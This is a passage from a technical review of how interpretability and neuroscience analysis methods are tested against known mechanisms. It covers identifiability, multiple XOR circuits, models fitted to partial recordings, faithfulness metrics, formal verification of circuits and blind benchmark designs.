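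A method that never reports anything would pass every negative control, so researchers also need a positive control, a case where the effect is known to be present. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026), a study of how additional training changes a model's activations, includes both. It compares its SAE with a random one, and it checks whether one of its analyses can detect a kind of training that is known to have an effect. The analysis failed this check because the smallest change it could detect was about three times as large as the one this training had produced in another part of the study. If it had found no effect from another kind of training, that would not have been evidence that there was none.

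## When several mechanisms explain the same data

Every recovery score compares a method's answer with the correct one, but the data may fit several mechanisms equally well. A mechanism is identifiable if the data rule out every other mechanism except those researchers have agreed to treat as equivalent to it. Let *P*(θ) be the data that mechanism θ would produce. Then θ is identifiable if *P*(θ′) = *P*(θ) only for mechanisms θ′ that are equivalent to θ. Identifiability depends on the kind of data, the candidate mechanisms and the agreed equivalences, but not on the analysis method. If two candidates would produce exactly the same data, no method can tell them apart, and more data of the same kind won't help.

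### Rewriting the hidden variables

Suppose a circuit has a latent state *z*, receives an input *u* and produces the recorded activity *y*:

d*z*/d*t* = *Az* + *Bu*, and *y* = *Cz*.

The matrix *A* describes how the latent variables influence one another, *B* describes how the input enters, and *C* is the readout. Now choose any invertible matrix *M* and define new latent variables *z*′ = *Mz*. Since *z* = *M*⁻¹*z*′,

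d*z*′/d*t* = *M*(*Az* + *Bu*) = (*MAM*⁻¹)*z*′ + (*MB*)*u*, and *y* = (*CM*⁻¹)*z*′.

The rewritten system has different latent variables, different connections between them and a different readout, yet it produces exactly the same activity for every input.

For example, let two latent variables fade independently, so that d*z*₁/d*t* = −*z*₁ and d*z*₂/d*t* = −2*z*₂. The same system can be described with *z*₁′ = *z*₁ + *z*₂ and *z*₂′ = *z*₂. Then d*z*₁′/d*t* = −*z*₁ − 2*z*₂ = −*z*₁′ − *z*₂′, and the second variable now suppresses the first. Recordings of *y* therefore cannot show whether one latent variable suppresses the other. They can reveal the two rates of fading, 1 and 2, because the eigenvalues of *A*, −1 and −2, are the same for every *M*. A fair test can therefore require a method to recover the rates but not the connections. Comparisons of latent states using State *R*² also allow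 for such a change of variables.

### Two networks that compute exclusive-or

Different algorithms can also produce the same behaviour. Exclusive-or (XOR) is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, *a* and *b*, is 1. Two small networks might each compute it with two hidden units, *X* and *Y*:

- In Network 1, *X* is "*a* or *b*" and *Y* is "*a* and *b*". The output is "*X* and not *Y*".
- In Network 2, *X* is "*a* and not *b*" and *Y* is "*b* and not *a*". The output is "*X* or *Y*".

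| Inputs *a*, *b* | Network 1: *X*, *Y* | Network 2: *X*, *Y* | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The networks give the same output for all four possible inputs, so no input-output test can tell them apart. Reading the hidden units for the single input 1, 1 is enough to distinguish them, because both units are on in Network 1 and off in Network 2.

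Well-chosen interventions can also distinguish the two networks. Silencing *X* on the input 1, 0 changes the output to 0 in both, so it doesn't distinguish them. Silencing *X* on the input 0, 1 changes the output to 0 in Network 1 but leaves it at 1 in Network 2. The experimenter can also run the input 1, 0 but give *X* the value it has on 0, 1. Network 1 then still outputs 1, while Network 2 outputs 0.

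### An exhaustive search for explanations

Researchers can read every unit in a trained network and make any intervention. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether, with this access, the usual criteria of mechanistic interpretability narrow the possibilities to a single explanation. They trained networks to compute XOR, each with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. The networks were small enough that they could enumerate the candidate circuits and search extensively through the possible explanations.

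Some researchers look for a circuit first and then interpret it. To imitate this approach, Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network removed and kept those that made no errors. They then tried to assign each neuron a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that was consistent with its activations. One network contained 85 error-free circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or roughly 45,500 explanations in total.

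Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for the neurons that carry out its steps. The usual criterion, interchange intervention accuracy, is how often the algorithm and the network give the same output after a swap like those in the *InterpBench* training. Méloux and colleagues tried just two formulas for XOR on the same network and found 159 ways to match the formulas' steps to neurons with perfect accuracy, including some for each formula.

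Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one placement. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates. In a much larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

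Some of these explanations differ very little, although Méloux and colleagues describe most of them as incompatible. For one of their example networks, only four of 56 formulas for XOR passed the interchange test. Two of the four are "(*a* or *b*) and not (*a* and *b*)" and "not ((*a* and *b*) or neither)". Both use the same two neurons and differ only in whether a neuron's high or low state counts as "true". The other two formulas are related in the same way, and both compute XOR and then redundantly check that at least one input is 1. The four formulas therefore describe nearly the same algorithm, but they leave its location open, since either of two neurons could serve as the "*a* or *b*" step.

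Some of the circuit interpretations are similarly close. In one pair, the output neuron computes either "not *P*" or "*Q* and not *P*", where *P* and *Q* are the neurons that feed it. These gates differ only if *P* and *Q* are both 0, which never happens on ordinary inputs. A researcher could force both to 0 and check the output. The count of 45,500 therefore comes partly from treating near-duplicates as separate explanations, although Méloux and colleagues did leave out simple reversals of 0 and 1.

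The circuit criterion is also lenient because it requires a circuit to work alone but does not require the excluded neurons to be irrelevant. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard that requires an explanation to account for the whole network and justify whatever it leaves out.

### Overlapping answers in language models

Researchers can't enumerate every circuit in a language model, but they can examine every subset of a small group of neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) did this with two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from the first step alone. This usually made the model prefer the first step's answer ("France") to the final answer ("Paris"). Replacing the values of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

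Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Across three models, the full group changed the preferred answer for 28 questions. For 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. A researcher who found only one of those subsets might have called it the mechanism.

However, the two subsets may be parts of one distributed mechanism rather than rival mechanisms. The neurons' effects mostly added together, so each part could be large enough on its own, just as two separate groups of voters can each be large enough to swing a close election. This would also explain why separate subsets were more common when the model had been unsure of its answer (13 of 15 questions) than when it had been confident (4 of 13). Yavuz chose the dividing line between unsure and confident after seeing some of the results, so the comparison is only suggestive.

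### Models fitted to part of a circuit

Neuroscientists can usually record only a small fraction of a circuit. They often train a model network to reproduce the recordings and then analyse the model as a stand-in for the brain. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, tested this approach on two simulated circuits that add up an input over time. Both follow the equation

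τ d*z*/d*t* = −*z* + *Jz* + *bu*,

where *u* is the input, *b* describes how it enters, *J* holds the connections and τ is the time in which a single neuron forgets. A pattern of activity with a real eigenvalue λ below 1 fades with a time constant of τ/(1 − λ), so an eigenvalue of 0.99 gives a memory 100 times longer than a neuron's own.

One circuit was a line attractor, in which a single pattern of activity excites itself just enough to offset its decay. That pattern has an eigenvalue of 1, so the memory persists. The other was a feedforward chain, in which each pattern passes the signal to the next. The chain's eigenvalues are all 0, and the memory lasts only until the signal reaches the end.

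Qian and colleagues recorded 5 per cent of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a linear model with five latent variables to each recording, giving it the true input. The models reproduced the recorded activity very well, but both were line attractors, which was the wrong mechanism for the feedforward chain. The standard score for a line attractor is log₂ of the ratio between the two longest time constants, and researchers have taken a score above 1 as evidence of a line attractor. Both models scored above 6, so the longest time constant in each was more than 64 times the second longest.

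A short chain cannot retain a signal for long, so a model with few variables can reproduce slow activity only by making some of it sustain itself. Qian and colleagues also proved a version of this for an ideal chain driven by noise, when researchers record a fixed number of neurons at its end. As the unrecorded part of the chain gets longer, the fitted model approaches the correct connections between the recorded neurons, plus a false connection from one neuron to itself. That neuron is the one that receives input from the unrecorded part, so the model represents a slow signal from outside the recording as a loop inside it.

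The error can appear when the circuit's connectivity is non-normal (*JJ*ᵀ ≠ *J*ᵀ*J*), which roughly means that patterns of activity feed into one another instead of fading independently. For symmetric connections, which are always normal, Qian and colleagues proved that the fitted time constants never exceed the longest true one, and models fitted to 5 per cent of a line attractor's neurons correctly recovered it. In nonlinear circuits with non-normal connections, fitted models also produced steady oscillations that were impossible in the real circuit. Four fitting methods gave the wrong kind of dynamics, and adding hidden units to represent the missing neurons did not fix this.

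The five-variable model of the chain fit the data extremely well, but it could not have been right, because a long chain needs more than five variables. The common practice of choosing the smallest model that explains most of the variance would have made the error larger, since it would have selected two variables at most. Researchers have used models of this type to propose that a line attractor in the hypothalamus underlies aggressive states. The simulations show that a good fit to a partial recording is weak evidence for this proposal, though they do not show that it is wrong.

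*Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) reports that estimates of latent dynamics vary widely when researchers sample very few neurons, even if they know the true equations. In a simulated zebrafish circuit, *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) found that standard measures of prediction error could not identify the true model when that model had to forecast from past activity alone. Sensory input was sustaining the circuit's activity, so the true model decayed to rest without it, while a baseline that predicted no change kept its error low.

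A model can recover a system's hidden states accurately and still get their dynamics wrong. Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, fitted models to simulated data from the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe a neuron's voltage using three hidden "gates". The models received only current and voltage. When the experimenter controlled the voltage, the fitted models' states predicted the fastest gate with an *R*² above 0.99, but the rates of change they implied for that gate were badly wrong. One reason is that an error *e* in a gate's value contributes −*e*/τ to the error in its rate of change, where τ is the gate's time constant. An error of 0.01 shifts the rate by 0.1 per millisecond if τ is 0.1 milliseconds, but by only 0.002 per millisecond if τ is 5 milliseconds. The *R*² above 0.99 is also less impressive than it looks, because the voltage alone gave 0.976.

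### How a test can mark the wrong answer

These results mean that a method scored against a known mechanism may lose marks for giving a second correct description. Suppose the answer key for an XOR network lists one neuron as "*a* or *b*" and another as "not both", and a method reports "neither" and "both" for the same neurons. Comparing the labels one by one would give the method a score of zero, though its labels differ from the key only in which state of each neuron counts as true. If two neurons could each serve as the "or" step and the key lists only one, a method that reports the other gets both a false positive and a miss.

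A method may also score higher because its answer happens to be the one the designer chose. Training a network to follow a chosen algorithm ensures that the algorithm passes the swap tests, but not that every other algorithm fails them. If four formulas pass and a method picks one of them at random, it will match the designer's formula a quarter of the time, with no evidence favouring that formula over the other three. A method that prefers textbook algorithms could match much more often, because designers are likely to choose them too.

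Qian and colleagues' experiment shows how a biased method can pass a test. A developer who tried the fitting procedure only on the line attractor would conclude that it works, since it correctly identified a line attractor from 5 per cent of the neurons. But the procedure also gives that answer for the feedforward chain, where it is wrong.

### Accepting equivalent answers

One remedy is to accept every description in an equivalence class. If *E* is the set of descriptions equivalent to the designer's, a method's answer *ê* receives the score

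max over *e* in *E* of score(*ê*, *e*).

If the class includes reversed labels, the method that reported "neither" and "both" would get full marks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that methods also report the whole class, rather than one arbitrary member, when the evidence can't narrow it further. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, take a similar approach to brain circuits, with a theory that describes the possible solutions when researchers know the wiring diagram but not the physiological properties of individual neurons.

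Developers need to choose the class of equivalent mechanisms before running the method, and they should not make it too large. If every network with the same outputs counted as equivalent, Networks 1 and 2 would be the same mechanism and there would be nothing left to test. A larger class also makes guessing easier. If four of ten candidate answers count as correct instead of one, a random guess succeeds 40 per cent of the time rather than 10.

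Researchers can test whether two circuits in language models are equivalent. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits contained different connections, but those found with common words also worked on rare ones and vice versa. In the four larger models, a core of shared connections retained at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. As a positive control, the researchers applied the same tests to six small models trained to use two different rules, where ablation had confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the tests detected a difference. For the copying task, the tests could have missed a difference in accuracy of about one or two percentage points.

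But alternative circuits are not always equivalent. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. A benchmark designer therefore has to test for equivalence rather than assume it.

### Adding interventions or claiming less

Interventions can reduce the number of possible explanations, as in the XOR example. The position paper on dead salmons recommends them particularly for networks with several pathways that can each produce the behaviour. If the problem is that too many kinds of explanation are allowed, it recommends restricting the kinds. When at least one explanation answers every question correctly, asking fewer questions never helps, because it can't rule out any explanation and may allow more.

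Qian and colleagues also say the obvious way to check a proposed attractor is to perturb neural activity directly, but they don't specify how precisely the perturbation must target the neurons. A crude one might sometimes be enough. *Inferring circuit mechanisms from sparse neural recording and global perturbation* studies grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. Even a complete wiring diagram can't show whether these cells create the pattern or inherit it from elsewhere, but recording a few cells while perturbing the whole network might.

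*Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* shows how a test system can check such an intervention. Its method infers a small circuit from the responses of a trained network. The inferred connections had a correlation of 0.89 with the corresponding ones in the network, and weakening certain connections changed behaviour as the circuit predicted. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) gives conditions under which interventional data identify the latent dynamics, but only up to an affine map (multiplication by an invertible matrix plus a constant shift), so some ambiguity remains even with interventions.

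Researchers can also make the weaker claim that changing certain neurons is enough to change the answer. This may be true of several groups of neurons, whereas calling one group "the mechanism" implies that there is only one. Claims that two models share a circuit need similar care. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) compared circuits from two versions of a model that predicts steps in mathematical proofs. They found little overlap when they compared groups of connections, but a lot when they compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads. Much of the overlap in heads disappeared when they broke ties between heads at random.

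Some people object to settling for less than the true mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network has a unique underlying explanation, and that a faithful account must match its activations at every layer as well as its outputs. This requirement would distinguish Networks 1 and 2, whose hidden units differ. It would not distinguish two formulas that describe the same neurons with "true" and "false" reversed, but few people would care about that difference. The requirement is much harder to apply in neuroscience. A researcher recording from 5 per cent of the neurons cannot check whether an explanation matches the other 95 per cent, which held most of the memory in the feedforward chain.

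## Testing methods on networks whose mechanism is unknown

Scoring a method against the designer's description of a system can penalise a correct description that differs from the designer's, or reward a method for producing the kind of description the designer prefers. Lindsay instead proposes testing neuroscientists' tools on artificial networks that have learned a task, even though nobody knows which algorithm they learned. A researcher would analyse such a network as if it were a brain, then check the conclusion by experimenting on the network.

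Lindsay and David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, continued the argument in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* (2023). They expect the exercise to teach us about artificial networks and brains, but "most importantly" about the tools. *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* (2026), a review of how brains combine the senses, also lists testing experimental tools among the uses of trained networks.

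### Why test without an answer key

Lindsay worries that people who already know the answer may credit a method with finding it when they relied partly on their own knowledge. She also worries that developers build test data that are too tidy. A method that does well on such data may be good only at finding the simple mechanisms people already expect, whereas brains and trained networks could use many algorithms that nobody has thought of. Lindsay therefore considers the discovery of an unexpected mechanism much stronger evidence for a method.

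The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?* describes how Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained a network to recognise both faces and objects, then found by lesioning it that some units mattered for only one of the two. When they trained a network to categorise food as well, they expected no specialised units for food, because neuroscientists had no evidence of a food area in the visual cortex. The lesions revealed such units anyway, and other teams have since found areas specialised for food in the human brain. The researchers' expectations cannot have produced this result, but one success doesn't show how often lesions suggest specialisation where there is none, as they did on the 6502 chip.

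Lindsay prefers artificial networks to a chip because they are more like brains. Their units sum weighted inputs and pass the total through a nonlinear function, roughly as neurons do, and some networks trained to recognise objects also predict activity in the visual cortex of primates. Experimenters have full access to the networks, so nobody can blame a failed analysis on an unrecorded brain region or a change in the animal's state.

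Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) ask in *System Identification of Neural Systems* whether a model that reproduces neural recordings well must have the right architecture. Artificial networks suit this question because their architecture is known even if their algorithm is not.

One objection is that a trained network may not have a simple algorithm to find. Lindsay admits there is no guarantee that it does, but thinks it reasonable to expect some description shorter than a list of all the weights and activations. If extensive analysis found none, she would consider that result relevant to neuroscience. But it would be hard to interpret, because either a poor tool or the lack of a simple algorithm could produce it. Testing the tool on a network with a planted algorithm can help distinguish these explanations.

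### Checking a conclusion by experiment

When a network's mechanism is unknown, Lindsay relies on what she calls "experimentally-validated understanding". The analysis has to lead to a hypothesis about how the network works, which the researcher then tests with a further intervention.

Her worked example is a network that classifies images of handwritten digits with different types of noise added. She analyzes it with demixed principal component analysis (dPCA), a method for finding combinations of units whose activity depends on only one aspect of the task. Suppose two units respond to four kinds of image as follows.

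| Image | Unit A | Unit B | A + B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, blurred | 6 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| 3, speckled | 4 | 6 | 10 | −2 |
| 8, blurred | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 8, speckled | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |

Both units respond to the digit and the noise, but the sum of their responses depends only on the digit, and the difference only on the type of noise. In a real layer, dPCA searches for such combinations among hundreds of units and measures how much of each combination's variation comes from the digit, the noise, or an interaction of the two.

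If dPCA finds clean combinations, they suggest that the layer keeps information about digits separate from information about noise. To test this, the experimenter removes the noise part of the activity and runs the rest of the network. In the example, the experimenter sets A − B to its average, 0, which leaves both units at 5 whenever the digit is a 3 and at 2 whenever it is an 8. Lindsay would expect the network to classify digits better afterwards.

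The possible outcomes correspond to her four grades. If every combination still mixes digit and noise, dPCA gets the lowest grade. A partial separation gets the second, since it might offer some intuition but no clear experiment. A clean separation gets the third because it shows the experimenter which activity to remove. If removing that activity then improves classification, dPCA gets the top grade. The example is hypothetical, and a result would apply only to that network.

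Tuning curves have already failed a test like this. Lindsay's team found units in an image-recognition network that responded only to certain objects, which would usually suggest that the units help the network recognise those objects. When the team traced the flow of information, they found that these units had nothing to do with the network's overall ability to identify things.

The experimenter also has to choose a layer, a number of components and how much improvement counts as success. Lindsay accepts that such judgements are unavoidable. This is one reason she wants researchers to fix their tests in advance, perhaps by registering the plan publicly, and to report every test. Otherwise someone could try a worthless tool on many networks and publish only its lucky successes.

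### When a prediction comes true for another reason

A confirmed prediction may support less than the researcher hoped. If removing the noise part of the activity improved digit recognition, that would show that this activity had been interfering with recognition, but not how the network had separated the noise from the digit or how later layers recognise a 3. The check can also fail when the analysis is right. If later layers already ignore the noise, removing it does not change recognition, and dPCA is rated lower even though it described the layer correctly.

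A confirmation also means little if rival hypotheses predict the same result. Méloux and colleagues found that many explanations of one small network passed the same tests, so a researcher should look for an experiment where the leading explanations predict different results.

Interventions can also create effects of their own. Grant, Han and colleagues showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) that common interventions often push a network's activations into states that ordinary inputs don't produce. They call this harmless if it makes no difference to the network's behaviour, and "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway. An experiment can then confirm a hypothesis through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

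Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit computes

*a*(*x*) = max(0, *u* · *x* − *b*),

where *x* is the input to a layer and *u* is a direction. The threshold *b* is higher than the largest value of *u* · *x* on any of the test prompts, so the unit stays silent on all of them. An intervention that pushes *x* past the threshold switches the unit on, and this can change the model's answer. Liu and Chen could switch the planted units off again to see whether a successful intervention had depended on them.

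Distributed alignment search, one of the interventions tested, uses training to find a direction in the activations along which swapping values between two prompts changes the answer as the hypothesis predicts. Training selects whichever direction changes the answer most easily, whether or not the model normally uses it. On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", 81 to 100 per cent of the search's successes came mainly from planted pathways that drove individual neurons outside their normal range. On subject–verb agreement, the share ranged from under 1 per cent in GPT-2 small to 76 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B.

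Liu and Chen also could not identify these false successes by measuring how unusual the altered activations were. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures did worse than chance, because false successes tended to lie closer to natural activity than genuine ones. They got better results by holding later neurons within their natural range and measuring how much of the effect disappeared. This test worked well unless every neuron in the planted pathway already stayed within its range.

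Planted pathways can't show how often hidden ones occur naturally. In unmodified models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their natural range. The exception was a search barred from using the most obvious directions, where up to 49 of 154 successes on subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B looked suspicious. Liu and Chen's check caught 80 to 94 per cent of the false successes it was designed to detect, but under 3 per cent of those from pathways that kept each neuron within range, so the low rates in unmodified models may undercount false successes.

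This problem probably affects the dPCA experiment less than a trained search, because dPCA finds its patterns in the network's ordinary activity and is not optimized to change the output. Removing a pattern can still put the network in an unnatural state, so the experimenter should check for that.

### When faithfulness favours the worse circuit

Researchers often use a faithfulness test to confirm a claim about a circuit. Geng and colleagues asked whether such a test identifies the better of two circuits. They used four tasks with hand-found circuits and ten tasks from *InterpBench*. They compared only circuits of equal size, because a larger circuit would have an advantage.

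They scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts as

*F* = −average *D*(*p* ‖ *q*),

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the full model and the circuit give to each possible output, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if *p* and *q* are identical and grows as they differ. They computed *F* with three kinds of replacement for the signals outside the circuit: values from other prompts (resampling), averages, and zeros. A second score, *Q*, measured behaviour on 100 new prompts, always with resampling. For most tasks, *Q* is the percentage of answers on which the circuit and the full model agree. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the higher *F* has the lower *Q*.

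The circuits came from four automatic discovery methods, each run 30 times per task. The table shows how often *F* misranked two circuits from the same method on the four tasks with hand-found circuits. The numbers in brackets are the average loss in *Q*, in percentage points, from choosing the wrong circuit in a misranked pair.

| Discovery method | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
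| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Choosing at random would misrank about half the pairs, so faithfulness under resampling is informative but far from reliable. Its mistakes in that experiment were mostly small. With 100 prompts and three sets of replacement values per prompt, one percentage point is roughly three answers in 300, so some of these misrankings may be due to chance. Replacement with zeros is harder to defend. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues edited the hand-found circuit for a task about comparing years. Replacement with zeros misranked 53 per cent of the pairs, and the circuit it wrongly ranked higher scored about 26 points lower on average.

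Geng and colleagues blame the replacement signals, which also feed into the components inside the circuit. A circuit may therefore score well because it tolerates artificial inputs. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs whose *Q* differed by at least half a point and whose misranking persisted on new prompts. They restored some of the outside signals to their values in the intact model, trying up to 50 different sets of signals per pair. For 96 pairs, at least one set corrected the ranking on both the original and the new prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5 per cent of the groups of connections was enough.

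This is good evidence that the replacement signals contributed to the mistakes in these pairs. However, the pairs were not a random sample, and with so many attempts, some close rankings may have reversed by chance. Restoring the signals is also not a better way to score circuits, because the restored signals may contain information that the circuit could not compute itself.

"Worse" in this study means worse at reproducing behaviour on held-out prompts under one fixed intervention, not further from the known mechanism. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's outputs without being the actual mechanism. In their results, circuits from EAP-IG agreed with the full model slightly more often on average than the built-in circuit did on nine of the ten *InterpBench* tasks, and tied with it on the tenth. Ranking circuits by *Q* would often put another circuit above the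 one the designers trained into the network.

A tool's grade in Lindsay's scheme could therefore depend on whether the experimenter uses zeros or resampled values, so that choice belongs in the plan researchers fix in advance.

### Proving what a circuit does

A faithfulness score covers only the inputs tested. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove statements about every input in a continuous region, such as all images that differ only slightly from a given one. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network and use a verification program to bound the difference between the two outputs.

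Let *N*(*x*) be the network's output and *C*(*x*; *r*) the circuit's output when everything outside it has the values *r*. Hadad and colleagues prove two kinds of agreement, within a tolerance δ:

- Input robustness: ‖*C*(*z*; *r*) − *N*(*z*)‖ ≤ δ for every input *z* in the region, with *r* fixed.
- Patching robustness: ‖*C*(*x*; *r*) − *N*(*x*)‖ ≤ δ for each chosen input *x* and every *r* that inputs in the region can produce.

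Patching robustness partly solves the problem of choosing replacement values, because it covers all the values that the network can produce on the given inputs. On four image data sets, between 9.5 and 46.5 per cent of the circuits found by sampling inputs were input-robust. All the circuits found by verification were input-robust, and they were only somewhat larger. Verification took between 3 and 50 minutes on average to find a circuit, compared with under a second for sampling, and it currently works only for small networks.

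Hadad and colleagues also prove that a circuit is minimal, in one of four senses. Their toy network has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and six components. Component *v*₁ equals *x*₂, *v*₂ and *v*₃ equal *x*₁, *v*₄ and *v*₅ equal the exclusive-or of the inputs, and *v*₆ is always 0. The output is the exclusive-or of all six components, which always equals *x*₂ because the duplicates cancel out.

| Type of minimality | Requirement | Example |
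|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is indispensable | *v*₁ to *v*₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks the circuit | *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | *v*₂, *v*₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | *v*₁ |

The component *v*₁ alone gives the right output for every input, and so does the pair *v*₂ and *v*₄, but the network combines all six components. *v*₁ can be proved to be the smallest circuit that works, but the proof doesn't show that the network computes its answer from *v*₁ alone.

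In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) proved properties of a circuit in a network the size of GPT-2, but first had to rebuild the network by removing its normalisation steps, replacing some attention heads with short symbolic programs, and adjusting only the parts that read the programs' results. A solver then confirmed that a circuit with three connections chose the correct closing quotation mark for all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. The proof applies to the rebuilt network and those prompts. In an earlier trial on a small network, ordinary retraining restored the right behaviour but let the network bypass the installed program, so Somani designed the later training to prevent new bypasses.

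Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run a discovery method on many random subsets of the examples and keep the components that it selects almost every time. With 99.9 per cent confidence, these components would remain in the circuit after a limited number of changes to the examples (one change in the main image experiments). A discovery method with a consistent bias could also meet this standard of stability, since it would keep selecting the same wrong components. Anani and colleagues warn against treating a certified circuit as a complete explanation.

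Tan and colleagues observe that formal methods of this kind certify the behaviour of a model or circuit but do not provide a unique correct circuit. They consider networks with built-in circuits the clearest source of correct answers.

### Hiding the answer from the analyst

To keep the known answer from guiding the analysis, one team could plant a mechanism in a network and keep it secret while another team analyses the network. The analysts would submit their answer and settings before the designers revealed the mechanism. This would address Lindsay's first worry and still produce a recovery score.

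*Pando* (2026) uses a similar design. It trains language models to make yes-or-no decisions by following a decision tree, a series of questions about an input with ten named fields. An agent that does not know the tree sees a model's decisions on ten random inputs and has to predict the model's decisions on new ones. Some agents also receive an interpretability tool's output for the same ten inputs, so comparing the two groups' accuracy shows what the tool adds. An agent might predict many decisions correctly without working out the whole tree. Because the tree is known, *Pando* can also check whether a tool picks out the fields that affect the decision.

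Keeping the answer secret is harder when the analyst is a language model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 that proposes several hypotheses about a circuit component, chooses experiments to test them, and repeats this until it reaches an explanation. Such an agent's training data may describe a published circuit, so designers need to plant new mechanisms and should use each one only once.

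The analysts should not be able to guess the answer from a short list of likely tasks. Some networks should have no planted mechanism, as negative controls.

Lindsay's worry about tidy test data remains. Designers can plant less tidy mechanisms, such as two rules that apply to different inputs or several redundant pathways to the same answer. But they can plant only mechanisms somebody has thought of, so a blind test cannot show whether a method would find an entirely unfamiliar one.

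## Which criteria of understanding such tests can check

Researchers may learn little from a method that recovers a test system's ground truth if that ground truth is only a list of parts. Scientists have proposed at least eight criteria for understanding a system. Some require a person to locate the parts involved in a behaviour, predict the behaviour, predict the effects of interventions, repair a fault, or replace a part with a synthetic one. More ambitious criteria require a description at each of Marr's three levels, a hierarchical account like an engineer's, or a summary short enough for a person to reason with. Researchers could score most of these on a test system, but so far they have mainly scored the location of parts.

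### Locating the parts

Both fields usually start with location, a criterion that nobody in particular proposed. Jonas and Kording regard knowing where a function is located as only the beginning of understanding. But location is easy to score, because the method's answer and the answer key are both lists that can be compared using precision and recall.

This may be why most existing tests stop there. Khan and colleagues observe that Tracr, TracrBench, InterpBench and MIB all test whether a method finds a circuit, but not whether it can explain the components. Similarly, spike-sorting benchmarks count the neurons a program finds, and tests with planted features count the features an SAE finds. The toolkit for inferred dynamics goes further by also scoring the latent states and the inputs.

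Knowing the true list of components is still valuable, because faithfulness is a poor substitute for it. Geng and colleagues altered the built-in circuits of ten InterpBench models by replacing some components with others from outside the circuit. In one model, faithfulness measured with zero ablation ranked the altered circuit above the built-in one in 72 per cent of comparisons. In those cases, the altered circuit's rate of agreement with the full model's answers was on average 61 percentage points lower than the built-in circuit's. Comparing the circuits with the known list would have avoided this error, but even a perfect location score does not show what each component does.

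### Predicting behaviour

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, expect explanations of neural networks to help people predict what the networks will do in a wide range of situations. A tester scores this by comparing an analyst's predictions for new inputs with the test system's outputs.

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of this kind, with over 2,000 known functions. Some are formulas or operations on strings, and others are factual rules, such as giving a country's capital unless the country is in South America. The analyst is a language model that can run a function on inputs it chooses but cannot look inside it. It then describes the function in words and, for some categories of function, also writes code that imitates it.

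If *f* is the true numeric function and *g* the analyst's code, the code passes if

mean[(*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))²] / mean[*f*(*x*)²] < 0.1

for *x* between −128 and 128. Code for a string function has to give exactly the right output on test inputs. To score a description in words, a second language model reads it and picks which of three input–output pairs came from the function, so guessing succeeds a third of the time.

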